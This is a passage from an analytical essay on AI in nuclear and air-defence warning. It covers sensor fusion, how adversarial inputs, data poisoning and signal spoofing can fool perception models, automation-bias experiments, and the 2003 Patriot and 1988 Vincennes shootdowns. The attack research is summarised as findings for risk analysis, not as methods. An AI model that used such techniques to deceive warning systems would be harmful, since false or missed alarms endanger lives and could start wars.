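In a crisis, however, American practice could weaken the requirement for a second sensor. Barrett and colleagues quote Blair's account that NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence (its general estimate of whether an attack was likely). Positive indications from any two could justify high confidence. In a tense period the intelligence estimate might already be positive, so a positive indication from one faulty sensor would be enough.

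Tension can reasonably raise the estimate, because the prior should reflect how likely an attack is in the circumstances. In the figures used here, the crisis makes an attack about a thousand times as likely. A second independent sensor has about the same effect on the estimate, so both cases come out at 91 per cent. NORAD's rule would make sense if a crisis really raised the probability that much, but it would be reckless if the crisis raised it only tenfold.

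Crisis procedures can also produce more false alarms. Blair reported that in a nuclear crisis NORAD was prepared to treat the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it. In the regional warning system that Hayes describes, an operator normally had to take two separate actions to release a missile report, but in a crisis the site commander could reduce this to one. If such changes made false alarms ten times as common, a single alarm in the crisis would be true 50 per cent of the time instead of 91 per cent.

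### When one program combines the sensors

A commander can use one sensor to check another only if she can see each sensor's output. Many AI systems instead combine the data into one verdict, a technique known as sensor fusion. Richter and Tom acknowledge that fusion can reduce the effect of noise in any one sensor, keep the system working if a sensor fails, and speed up detection. But a fused verdict may make it hard to trace a detection back to the sensors behind it. An officer who sees "attack, 97 per cent" can't tell whether the satellite and the radar both detected an attack or the satellite data outweighed a radar that detected nothing.

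Richter and Tom are particularly worried about China. It has built the infrared satellites and large radars that dual phenomenology requires, but researchers linked to its armed forces have concentrated on fusing data quickly and on using AI to separate real alarms from false ones. Richter and Tom conclude that China probably lacks a firm rule of independent confirmation. They caution that the evidence is indirect, since it comes mostly from technical journals, and that China could fuse data and still have such a rule, because an officer could treat the fused verdict as advice and also look at each sensor's own assessment.

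The best recent tests of fused models come from self-driving cars. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five models that combine camera and radar data, altering the data from one sensor at a time. Moderate disturbance of the camera images made the models much worse at detecting objects and judging distance, even though the radar data were still good. Disturbing the radar data did much less harm, which the researchers attribute mainly to the models' heavy dependence on the camera.

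In another test, simulated with 400 recorded driving scenes, Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, forged matching signals for a camera and a laser rangefinder so that both seemed to detect the same object. In 85.5 per cent of attempts, they deceived a model that fuses data from the two sensors. They had deliberately produced the shared error in the last column of the table. Even so, *SoK* (2026), a review of research on attacks against self-driving cars, found that researchers who demonstrate an attack on one sensor often recommend fusion as the defence without testing it.

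The 85.5 per cent figure cannot be applied to missile-warning networks, which track hot plumes and objects in space rather than identifying nearby objects in traffic, as a car does. The tests do show that adding a sensor to a model does not always add an independent check. How far a warning can be trusted also depends on the program's design. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop put the older rule-based programs that merge warning data among the lower-risk uses of AI, and engineers can usually trace such a program's output back through its rules.

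A fairly simple remedy would be to have one program assess the satellite data and another the radar data, and to show officers both answers before any combined one. Richter and Tom mention this arrangement as a sign that a state is keeping its sensors separate. It would lose some of the speed and sensitivity of fusion but give people a check they could use.

### Learning about attacks that have not happened

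*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports widespread concern that history offers too few nuclear crises to train AI systems on. Real data is plentiful for some tasks, such as recognizing a rocket plume, because warning sensors regularly record test missiles and space launches. For a large surprise attack, which might involve decoys, jamming and damaged sensors, a program could train only on simulations.

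A brittle system may show no weakness until conditions change. Armed forces use radar imaging to find vehicles at night and through cloud. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) found that a model for recognizing targets in radar images relied more on the background than on the target. Such a model can do well in tests as long as vehicles appear against familiar ground. When a launcher moves to a different landscape, the clues the model learned may disappear.

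The model might also give a wrong answer a high confidence score. The score comes from the same learned patterns as the answer, so it may not fall when those patterns no longer apply. In *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, Higgins (2025) warns of false conclusions that look accurate. A human analyst who sees an unfamiliar image can at least report that it is strange. The Federation of American Scientists workshop found that people still know little about the circumstances in which AI models will fail.

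Higgins suggests using several algorithms trained on different data, so that bad data in one set would not mislead them all. This would perhaps help less against ignorance of what an attack looks like. If every team bases its simulations on the same intelligence estimate of how Russia would attack, the simulations will all share any mistaken assumptions in it. The algorithms could then agree because they share an error, as two sensors with a common fault can.

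### Errors that somebody causes

The errors described so far are accidental, caused by sunlight, worn parts or poor training. An opponent can also cause errors deliberately, and each method calls for a different defense. The opponent may design an object or signal that exploits a weakness in a particular model, called an adversarial input. A person looking at the same picture might see nothing wrong. The opponent may also corrupt the examples from which the model learns, called data poisoning, or spoof the sensor itself. If a radar receives a convincing false echo, even a careful operator with no other source of information may be deceived along with the software.

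Published work on military-type sensing has mostly tried to make machines miss things. *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (2026) reports a method that hid people from infrared detectors better than earlier methods did, in both computer and physical tests. For radar images, *SAIPAS* (2025) simulated a physical deception that fooled one target-recognition model 69.1 per cent of the time, although the attacker had complete knowledge of the model. Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, also deceived radar-image detectors, but their method has not yet been used physically.

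These demonstrations give good reason to distrust software that searches for vehicles or people. They are weaker evidence about a false nuclear alarm, because hiding a vehicle in an image is a different task from making a system report a missile attack that isn't there. A real opponent would also rarely know the defender's model as well as the researchers knew the models they tested.

Poisoning training data seems harder in practice than its reputation suggests. Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025), at the Dutch institute TNO, tested it on software that detects military vehicles. In *AutoDetect*, they found that the attack could work only if they altered a substantial part of the training data, which made them doubt that it was practical. They used a small set of images they had gathered themselves, because suitable military data are scarce. That scarcity also encourages developers to use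 public images and ready-made models, which an opponent could tamper with more easily than a guarded military archive.

Forged signals have already appeared outside the laboratory. Ships broadcast their positions through a public tracking system, and in June 2021 it showed a British destroyer and a Dutch frigate leaving Odesa and approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol. H. I. Sutton reported in USNI News that live webcams showed both ships still moored in Odesa. The webcams exposed the forgery because they did not depend on the tracking system, whereas a program that relied only on the broadcast positions would have placed two NATO warships outside a Russian base. False satellite-navigation signals have also made ships and airliners report plainly wrong positions.

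### Who would gain from a forged attack

A nuclear-armed rival has little reason to convince its opponent that missiles are on the way, since the opponent might launch real ones in response. The rival could still benefit from false alarms too unconvincing to trigger a launch. After enough of them, crews might stop trusting the machine and would then respond more slowly to a true warning. In a conventional conflict, a rival might fake an attack to make the defender waste interceptors, or to learn how its defences react.

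A third party that wants two other states to fight has a clearer motive, as long as neither finds out. Barrett and colleagues modelled a related case, in which terrorists explode a nuclear weapon in the United States or Russia and the victim mistakes it for an attack by the other. They had so little evidence that they let each probability in the chain take any value between 0 and 1, a choice they called "somewhat arbitrary". The model therefore shows a possible route to war but not how likely it is. Detonation sensors would not protect against this mistake, because they would correctly report a nuclear explosion that the victim then blamed on the wrong party.

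Under the crisis practice that Blair described, a disabled sensor could itself have counted as a sign of attack, so someone forging a warning might not even have to fake a missile.

Forgers, unlike failing computer chips, can also choose when to cause a false alarm, and one who wanted to start a war would wait for a crisis. The table's figure of 99 per cent reliability for two alarms in a crisis depends on the assumption that a shared error is equally likely every day. If forged alarms reached both sensors on one crisis day in 100, as often as real attacks, two alarms would be true only about half the time. Nobody has good evidence for the rate of forgery, but an adviser who ignores it is in effect assuming that the rate is close to zero.

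An attacker preparing a real strike wants the machine to make the opposite error and miss the launch, or to delay its warning by two or three minutes, which could use up much of the time available to decide. The research on hiding objects is more relevant to this danger than to provocation. SIPRI also notes that cyberattacks could make an AI system slow or unavailable at a crucial moment without changing its output.

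### How hard the deception would be

Faking the warning signs of a nuclear attack on the United States would be extremely difficult. The satellites would have to show missile plumes in plausible places, if possible from more than one angle. Minutes later, radars would have to show objects on paths that fitted those plumes. Hayes's list of American warning radars includes sites in Alaska, Massachusetts, California, Greenland and Britain. According to Barrett and colleagues, NORAD would normally report high confidence only if more than one radar confirmed the satellite warning, so a forger seeking such a report would usually have to deceive at least two radars as well as the satellites. The false attack would also have to make sense to people following the rival's forces by other means.

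This reply is strong where officers can compare several independent sensors. A forger who got into the software that combines the sensors' readings would have an easier task, because altering the combined picture might have the same effect as faking every reading. That is another reason to keep the separate readings available.

Other nuclear states may have fewer safeguards. Barrett and colleagues describe Russian procedures that allow a missile-attack signal based on radars alone, though with somewhat stricter criteria and longer tracking. That matters more if Russia's satellites are not working, as Postol reported in 2017. In South Asia, even if there is a second sensor, its data may arrive too late to be useful. Even with good satellites and radars, dual phenomenology works best against ballistic missiles. Richter and Tom point out that cruise missiles and bombers give off much less heat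 and do not follow predictable paths.

The reply is weakest in conventional air and sea defence, where a ship's crew may have one radar track and a few seconds to judge it. The United States deliberately accepts a similar weakness in its warning of regional missile attacks. Hayes quotes the 2011 instruction on "assured" warning, under which commanders want the fastest possible report of a short-range missile and accept that more reports will be false. This is sensible when the main response is to take shelter, because an unnecessary trip to a bunker does little harm. It is more dangerous when the same report goes to an automated battery or to a commander deciding whether to strike the launch site.

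A mistake at this level could also reach the nuclear system, because the regional and strategic warning networks shared their infrared satellites and a single control station sorted the data between them. Under the instruction, assigning a missile to the wrong category is a serious reporting error, because the category prompts action at both the operational and the strategic level. In a conventional war between nuclear-armed states, a false report that commanders had accepted for the sake of speed could set off a strategic alarm when everyone involved already thought an attack was likely.

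## What experiments show about automation bias

A false warning does little harm if the people who receive it can tell that it is false. The third premise of the case against automation is that people under pressure may fail to do so. Psychologists have tested parts of this premise since the early 1990s, mostly by giving students, pilots or doctors a computer aid that is usually right and recording what they do when it is wrong.

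### Omission, commission and sensible trust

Researchers divide automation bias into omission errors and commission errors. A person makes an omission error by failing to act because an automated aid gave no prompt, although other evidence called for action. For example, a warning officer might overlook a missile on a radar screen because the software had raised no alarm. A person makes a commission error by following the aid's wrong advice although other evidence contradicts it. The officer would make this error by reporting an attack because the software indicated one, when a radar that should have detected the missiles showed nothing.

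Both definitions assume that the person had other evidence to consult. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, argue that this evidence must be within practical reach of someone with the right training. The air-defence officer described earlier had no time to call another radar station. If she fired at an airliner because the software labelled it hostile, she would not be showing automation bias, and training her to distrust the software would not give her better evidence.

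Trusting a good machine is not a bias. If an aid is right 99 times in 100 and its user only 80, the user should usually follow it, and will sometimes be wrong as a result. An officer who accepts a wrong label because standing orders tell him to is not showing automation bias either, and Kahn and colleagues would attribute his mistake to the commanders who wrote the orders. Complacency, which means checking an automated process too rarely, is harder to separate from automation bias. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, treat following advice without checking it as much the same lapse.

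Rejecting a machine's good advice, known as algorithm aversion, can be just as dangerous. Researchers have blamed automation bias for Patriot missile crews shooting down friendly aircraft in 2003, and algorithm aversion for the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The kind of mistake an aid makes may affect whether people trust it too much or too little. Bartlett and McCarley's *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation whose response bias matches their own* (2018) cites evidence that people disregard an aid prone to false alarms more than one prone to misses. Missile-warning systems give many false alarms, so their operators may be more inclined to doubt than believe them.

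### A simulated cockpit with reliable gauges

Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA's Ames Research Center, describes an experiment in which eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. Most of their attention went to keeping a marker aligned with a moving target, using a joystick. They also had to press a button when the aircraft passed a point on the map or when a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and which button to press. Skitka's team warned them that the aid could fail but told them that the gauges and map were always right, so they knew which to believe if the two disagreed.

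Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six, so it was 94 per cent reliable in each respect. The aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for the unaided students. An event counted as missed only if the student pressed nothing, so a student who noticed something but pressed the wrong button did not miss it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of them followed all six.

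The same students still scored higher overall than those who had no aid. The table gives the average number of correct responses, and its middle row is the last row minus the first.

| Events | Number | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid correct | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Aid silent or wrong | 12 | 5.64 | 11.83 |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The published version of the experiment can leave the opposite impression. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) wrote in the abstract of *Does automation bias decision-making?* that participants without the aid "out-performed" those who had it. *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), Aviation Today's account of the article, reported that the aided students missed 41 per cent of the unannounced events and the unaided students 3 per cent. These percentages match 2.44 and 0.18 out of six, so the abstract's claim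 seems to concern the events on which the aid failed.

Which group did better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The aid prevented about eleven mistakes on ordinary events and led to about six more when it failed. The unaided students did better if a mistake made when the aid fails does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as an ordinary one. In missile warning the difference in harm could be far larger, because confirming a false attack could help start a war, while taking an extra minute to classify a satellite launch may do no harm.

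The students followed most of the aid's wrong instructions even though they underestimated its reliability. On average they thought it was 81 or 82 per cent reliable, when it was 94 per cent reliable in each respect. Overconfidence in the aid therefore does not explain the result very well, and people can apparently rely on a machine too much without having an especially high opinion of it. The aided students also found the work as difficult as the unaided students did and were no better at tracking the target.

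### Checking too little, or looking without seeing

A student who follows a computer's wrong instruction may not have looked at the gauges, or may have looked and believed the computer anyway. Skitka tried to separate these explanations by giving students written scenarios, so that they did not have to check any instruments themselves. Seventy students imagined flying an aircraft with engine trouble, 69 driving a car and 61 supervising a nuclear power plant. In each scenario, a computer and the gauges disagreed, and the text gave the reliability of each. On average, the students did not favor the computer. In the aircraft scenario, they mostly followed whichever source was more reliable.

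Skitka concluded that the students in the simulator had failed to check the gauges, rather than checked them and discounted the readings. She considered this encouraging because designers can make a neglected gauge easier to notice. But the scenarios may have made the choice too easy. The students had no moving target to follow, and the text told them exactly how far to trust each source, which real operators seldom know.

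Manzey and colleagues recorded what people checked. They trained 56 engineering students to run a simulated space capsule's life-support system, in which a fault might be a blocked valve or a broken sensor. Forty-two then worked with an aid that diagnosed faults, and fourteen worked without one. The researchers warned the students with the aid to verify each diagnosis. Over three forty-minute blocks, the aid diagnosed eighteen faults correctly. The students using it sent the correct repair order almost every time, compared with about 91 per cent of the time for those without it.

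The aid then gave one wrong diagnosis, and 18 of the 42 students using it accepted it. Only one of the 14 students without an aid misdiagnosed the same fault. Each reading stayed hidden until a student clicked on it, so the researchers could see who had checked. Seven of the 18 had not opened every reading they needed. The other 11 had opened every reading that would have exposed the error and still ordered the wrong repair.

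The students who accepted the wrong diagnosis spent about as long on each reading as they had when the aid was right, while those who caught the error slowed down. Manzey and colleagues think that some people look at contrary information without taking it in, an effect they call "looking-but-not-seeing". Viewing time is indirect evidence, because a student could also understand a reading at a glance and still choose to believe the aid. But it suggests that a log showing an officer opened the radar display would not prove the officer had used it as a check.

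Professional pilots made a similar mistake in simulated flights that Aviation Today describes. When a computer falsely announced an engine fire, virtually all of them shut down the engine in response, even though the researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators could reveal a fire. The pilots later wrote that such a message alone was not enough. Mosier, Skitka and Heers also found that, when explaining their decisions, pilots in airline-type cockpits were apt to "remember" expected cues that had not appeared. If warning officers did the same, they might tell a commander in good faith that a second sensor had confirmed an alarm when it had not.

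It is less clear whether an aid does more damage when it recommends an action than when it only describes the situation. Manzey and colleagues summarise an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice on an aircraft. Wrong information did more harm when the aid also recommended a response than when it only identified where the ice was. But in Manzey and colleagues' own experiment, students made commission errors at roughly similar rates whether the aid only diagnosed a fault, also recommended steps, or carried out the steps after approval. Each group had fourteen students, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

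### When people see the evidence and still defer

Jovchevski and colleagues define weak automation bias as following a machine without consulting readily available contrary evidence. In strong automation bias, the person looks at that evidence and follows the machine anyway. They regard the weak form as a kind of negligence and find the strong form more troubling, because the person has given the machine's judgment authority over their own. If a warning centre's computer signalled an attack, an officer with weak bias would report it without opening the radar display, while one with strong bias would see that the display was empty and still report the attack.

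An experiment by Rosbach and colleagues has been cited as an example of the strong form of automation bias. Twenty-eight trained pathologists estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, with and without an AI's advice. In 560 estimates made with the AI, the pathologists gave up their own assessment for the AI's contrary recommendation 67 times. Their accuracy improved in 29 of these cases and worsened in 38. Time pressure did not make harmful changes more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

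It may be reasonable for a pathologist who is unsure to defer sometimes to a good machine, even though some of those decisions will turn out badly. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust is excessive when it exceeds what the machine's abilities justify, however unsure the person is. Their example is a loan officer who knows that a program has seen too few applicants of a certain kind but still accepts its rejection of one. That would be bias. The case for bias among the pathologists is less convincing, because the difference between 38 harmful changes and 29 helpful ones could be due to chance, and the result does not show that they could have known which recommendations to refuse.

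Another experiment they cite, by Klingbeil and colleagues, gives better evidence of deference. Participants judged from another player's record whether that player was likely to cooperate in a game. Among those who thought it very unlikely, 6 per cent cooperated when they received no advice, and 44 per cent did when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged cooperation. The same kind of advice from a human expert had no significant effect. Many people seem to have acted against their own reading of the evidence because of the AI label alone, though they were playing a game and risked little.

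Wrong advice also affects medical work, where users often have training that the students in the simulator lacked. In another study described by Jovchevski and colleagues, Lyell and colleagues had 120 final-year medical students prescribe drugs with a simulated decision-support system. In simpler cases, wrong support raised omission errors by 33.3 per cent and commission errors by 65.8 per cent compared with working without support. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, faulty AI advice made radiologists of every experience level less accurate at reading mammograms, although the least experienced were more likely to follow it. Experience does not always protect users, since experienced pilots in one cockpit study made more omission errors than inexperienced ones.

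### Why a second person may not help

Important military warnings usually pass through several people, which should make errors more likely to be caught. Skitka tested the simplest case by comparing 48 students who used the flight simulator alone with 48 two-person crews. In each crew, the pilot flew and pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot helped monitor the instruments and worked on multiplication problems that stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

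On average, participants missed 1.85 of six events that the automated aid did not announce and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. Skitka found no significant difference between crews and individuals, and published the same conclusion with Mosier and Burdick in an aviation psychology journal. Neither an on-screen reminder to verify nor an order to verify every instruction made a significant difference, but students followed fewer wrong instructions after learning specifically about the two kinds of error.

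If two people noticed things independently and each missed 31 per cent of the unannounced events, roughly the average in the experiment, both would miss the same event only about 10 per cent of the time. One possible reason the crews did worse than this is social loafing, which means putting less effort into a task because other people share it. Skitka cites an experiment in which groups of three made more than twice as many errors as individuals when watching a computer screen for brief flashes.

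People may see the computer as a partner who has taken over part of the job. In Skitka's first experiment, students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility also tended to follow more of its wrong instructions (the correlation was 0.66, where 1 is a perfect match). But they answered the questionnaire after the flights, so their answers may reflect how they had used the aid rather than why.

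The co-pilots were also poorly placed to act as independent checkers because they looked at the same display as the pilots, had sums to finish and could not press the buttons. Officers at the American command posts that could compare raw sensor data with NORAD's version had a better chance of noticing a mistake. Skitka's result applies more closely to a room where everyone looks at the same software output and assumes somebody else has checked it.

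### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

Experiments with soldiers are much rarer than those with pilots and doctors. In 2022, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias in a survey that asked 9,000 adults from nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile in an imagined military task. The participants' reliance on AI followed a pattern resembling the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point.

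The cadets learned to recognise the aircraft by the taper of their wings and the shapes of their wing tips and tails. After five practice pictures, they had seven or ten seconds to classify each of ten more. In most rounds, they then received advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as thoroughly tested or as still in testing, and decided at random whether the advice would be right.

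To make the civilian group comparable to the cadets, Kahn and colleagues selected 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. They analysed the easier pictures, on which careful participants could verify the answer themselves. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. These percentages seem to include trials in which the AI was right, so this error was impossible. For trials with wrong AI advice, the researchers' statistical model gives 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the civilians. By either measure, the cadets' rate of commission errors was less than half the civilians' rate.

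The cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the civilians in 45.1 per cent. Kahn and colleagues infer that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. That inference depends on counting people as following the advice only if they switched their answer, so a cadet who was already right and kept that answer may have counted as rejecting correct advice.

The size of the sample makes this likely. The analysis covered 516 cadet trials, close to the number expected if it included every easier picture with AI advice. If the advice was right in about half of them, the cadets "rejected" correct advice 229 times out of roughly 258. It is hard to believe that they distrusted good advice so consistently, especially since they had identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly. About 45 per cent is therefore probably far too high an estimate of aversion.

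The practice scores also cast some doubt on the comparison between the groups. The civilians got 52 per cent right in practice, hardly better than guessing between two answers, even with no time limit. Someone who is guessing has little reason to stand by an answer when an adviser disagrees. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and still found fewer commission errors among the cadets. This makes it less likely that skill alone explains the difference, but the adjustment cannot show how civilians who understood the task would have responded.

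The cadets switched their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when told that the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when told that testing was incomplete. It made little difference whether the adviser was an AI or a human. These descriptions were no guide to accuracy, because the researchers made advice right or wrong at random under both. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is sensible if the claim about testing is true, but a real officer who judged software in this way would depend heavily on whoever certified it.

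The experiment has other limits. The pictures were simple, no lives depended on the answers, and the design could not detect omission errors. The two surveys took place three years apart, during which AI became much more familiar. The cadets were volunteers who could earn at most 0.1 per cent of their course points, and they came from one country, while the civilians came from several. Kahn and colleagues suspect that military and AI training helped the cadets, but say they cannot prove it. The result is a reason not to assume that soldiers will obey a machine more readily than civilians do, but it is weak evidence of how a tired crew would behave in a war.

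### From routine errors to a nuclear alarm

Researchers cannot run experiments during a real nuclear alarm, and the stakes of one might make officers more careful than students earning course credit. Mosier and colleagues found some support for this among airline-type pilots. Those who felt personally accountable for how they used automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors. However, the researchers' attempts to impose accountability had no significant effect. The careful pilots may have been more conscientious to begin with, so a commander might not get the same behaviour by threatening to hold people responsible.

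Serious consequences can also push people towards action. In Skitka's nuclear power plant scenario, students tended to follow whichever source recommended shutting down the reactor, even when it was not the more reliable one. The tendency was stronger when failing to act might release radiation. This caution is reasonable for a reactor, since an unnecessary shutdown loses only some electricity. A decision about launching missiles has no similarly safe option, but a President who fears losing the silo missiles might see launching as the protective step. He would then need less certainty to launch than the earlier formula requires, even though the formula already accounts for the harm of waiting.

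How officers present a warning could matter more than how much they trust computers. The students in the written scenarios received both reports together, with the reliability of each, and showed no preference for the computer. A missile-warning conference where participants hear the satellite and radar assessments separately is somewhat similar, but software that combines the assessments into one would remove that similarity. Participants still have to know how reliable each report is, and the experiments provide little evidence about what happens when senior officers disagree.

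Warning officers' experience with automated systems also differs from that of the participants in most of these experiments. The students had usually seen the aid get things right before it went wrong. American command posts held many routine display conferences in 1979, and none concerned a real attack. Officers with that experience have good reason to expect the next alarm to be false too, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983. This makes automation bias in favour of an attack warning less likely in peacetime than the simulator results might suggest. A crisis could weaken officers' expectation of a false alarm by making an attack seem plausible.

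Better software could also weaken officers' skepticism about warnings. If a program learned to discard nearly all the routine false alarms, so that officers saw only one doubtful warning every few years, they would lose most of their experience of the system being wrong, and the rare alarm would come from a machine with an excellent record. A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Manzey and colleagues report that in earlier experiments using the space-capsule task, participants checked the aid less if they had never seen it fail in training.

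The remaining errors may therefore be harder to catch, but a more accurate machine can still cause fewer mistakes overall. Skitka's students received wrong instructions on six events in every 100 and followed about 65 per cent of them, making roughly four mistakes. An aid that gave a tenth as many wrong instructions would cause only 0.6 mistakes per 100 events, even if nobody caught any. The danger is that planners will also rely on operators to catch errors as well as they did before. A planner who assumed that operators would catch nine errors in ten would expect 0.06 mistakes per 100 events, which is a tenth of the actual number if operators caught none.

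## Air-defence crews and their machines

Since the 1980s, air-defence crews have worked with software that tracks and classifies aircraft, often with minutes or seconds to decide whether to fire. Their accidents test the third premise under real danger, which the experiments could not reproduce. Inquiries investigate shootdowns, but nobody publishes a count of the wrong labels that crews noticed in time. The accidents can therefore show how crews miss an error but not how often they do.

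The best-documented cases come from two American systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Patriot is a ground battery with a radar, a control station and missile launchers, and Aegis links a warship's radar, computers and weapons. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compared their modes and found that they can do much the same things.

| What the crew leaves to the machine | Patriot mode | Aegis mode | The crew's position |
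|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Manual identification | Manual identification | In the loop |
| Labelling a track friendly, unknown or hostile | Automatic identification | Identification rules that the crew switches on | In the loop |
| Picking out threats for the crew to engage | Semi-automatic engagement | Auto SM | In the loop |
| Firing | Automatic engagement | Auto-Special | On the loop |

### A Tornado mistaken for a missile

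Early on 23 March 2003, local time, two British Tornado jets were returning to an air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. An American Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the second Tornado began its descent. Their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, coming straight at them. They queried it electronically, received no reply and fired. The Patriot missile killed both airmen on the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* names them as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

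The RAF board of inquiry found that Patriot had misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because its criteria were too broad. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot identified hostile missiles partly by their flight profile and partly by the lack of a friendly reply. Its programmers had set the criteria to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the descending Tornado met those criteria. The board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. In April 2003, US Central Command listed the munitions that Iraq had fired at coalition forces and Kuwait. The list, in Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, contains no anti-radiation missiles, so if it was complete, every Patriot report of one was a false alarm.

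The crew's main check was identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a transponder on the aircraft answers a coded radio query. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault unknown to its crew, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery could query the encrypted code but lacked the unencrypted codes that all coalition aircraft also used. Those codes might have helped, though a power failure might have stopped the transponder from answering either kind of query.

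The crew could not easily consult anyone else because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning only that the battery was cut off from the wider air picture. The crew were still in the loop and launched the missile themselves.

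The crew had about one minute to decide. The board thought that if they had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. Waiting was therefore the best check available, but a crew that believed a missile was coming at them had strong reason to fire immediately. Under the formula for a President's launch decision, if they thought wrongly firing and wrongly waiting were equally harmful, they needed to be only 50 per cent sure that it was a missile to fire.

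This is a weak case of automation bias in the psychologists' sense, because the crew had little contrary evidence to ignore. They also did what the Army had taught them. The board found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that their training covered generic threats but not the Iraqi ones or how to recognise false alarms. CENTCOM's investigation, summarised in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

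### When several operators agree

On 2 April a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot whose F/A-18 was on a bombing run near Karbala, CBS News reported. More people had a chance to catch this mistake. CENTCOM found that operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an incoming Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). If all three posts used the same data or the same classification rules, their agreement added little evidence that the identification was correct.

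Between these two incidents, an American F-16 pilot received an alert that a radar had targeted him, assumed it was Iraqi and fired a missile at what turned out to be a Patriot battery. An account reposted by the AI Incident Database also quotes Robert Riggs, a television reporter who was with the battery, as saying that its operators sometimes saw nonexistent ballistic missiles on their screens. This is one journalist's recollection, but it suggests that some crews who were under orders to trust the machine had reason to doubt it.

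By CENTCOM's count, Patriots also destroyed nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, so two of the eleven targets in these figures were allied aircraft. That proportion leaves out the aircraft that crews correctly did not fire on, so it is not an error rate.

### How the Army taught crews to rely on Patriot

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Board blamed a series of human and machine failures and found Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software poorly suited to the mission. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default because ballistic missiles leave so little time to decide. Critics said training relied on rote drills at the expense of judgment. Crews had also gained confidence in Patriot from its apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War.

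Automatic engagement is easier to justify against ballistic missiles than against aircraft. Nobody is aboard a ballistic missile, so a crew that fires at a false track mostly wastes an interceptor. But firing early can kill people when the software mistakes an aircraft for a missile. The Army seems to have taught its crews to trust the software's classifications equally, even though they differed greatly in reliability and in the harm a mistake could do.

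Switching Patriot to semi-automatic mode might not have been enough. In some of the 2003 incidents it was already in that mode, and an operator confirmed an engagement against a misidentified track. Kahn and colleagues quote one researcher who argued that a semi-automatic system with poorly trained operators is in practice fully automatic. An operator who has learned to confirm whatever the machine recommends delays the engagement slightly but hardly checks it.

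### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

The machine's data were right in an earlier accident, on 3 July 1988, when the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed about 290 people. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry, published as the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988), could compare the crew's memories with the ship's computer tapes, which recorded every track and many of the operators' button presses.

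| | The ship's recorded data | What members of the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder code | Mode III, which any aircraft can use | Mode II, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s |
| Altitude at missile launch | 12,950 feet and climbing | About 7,800 feet and descending |
| Speed at missile launch | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Position | Inside the civilian airway, about three miles from its centre | Away from the usual centre line and manoeuvring to attack |

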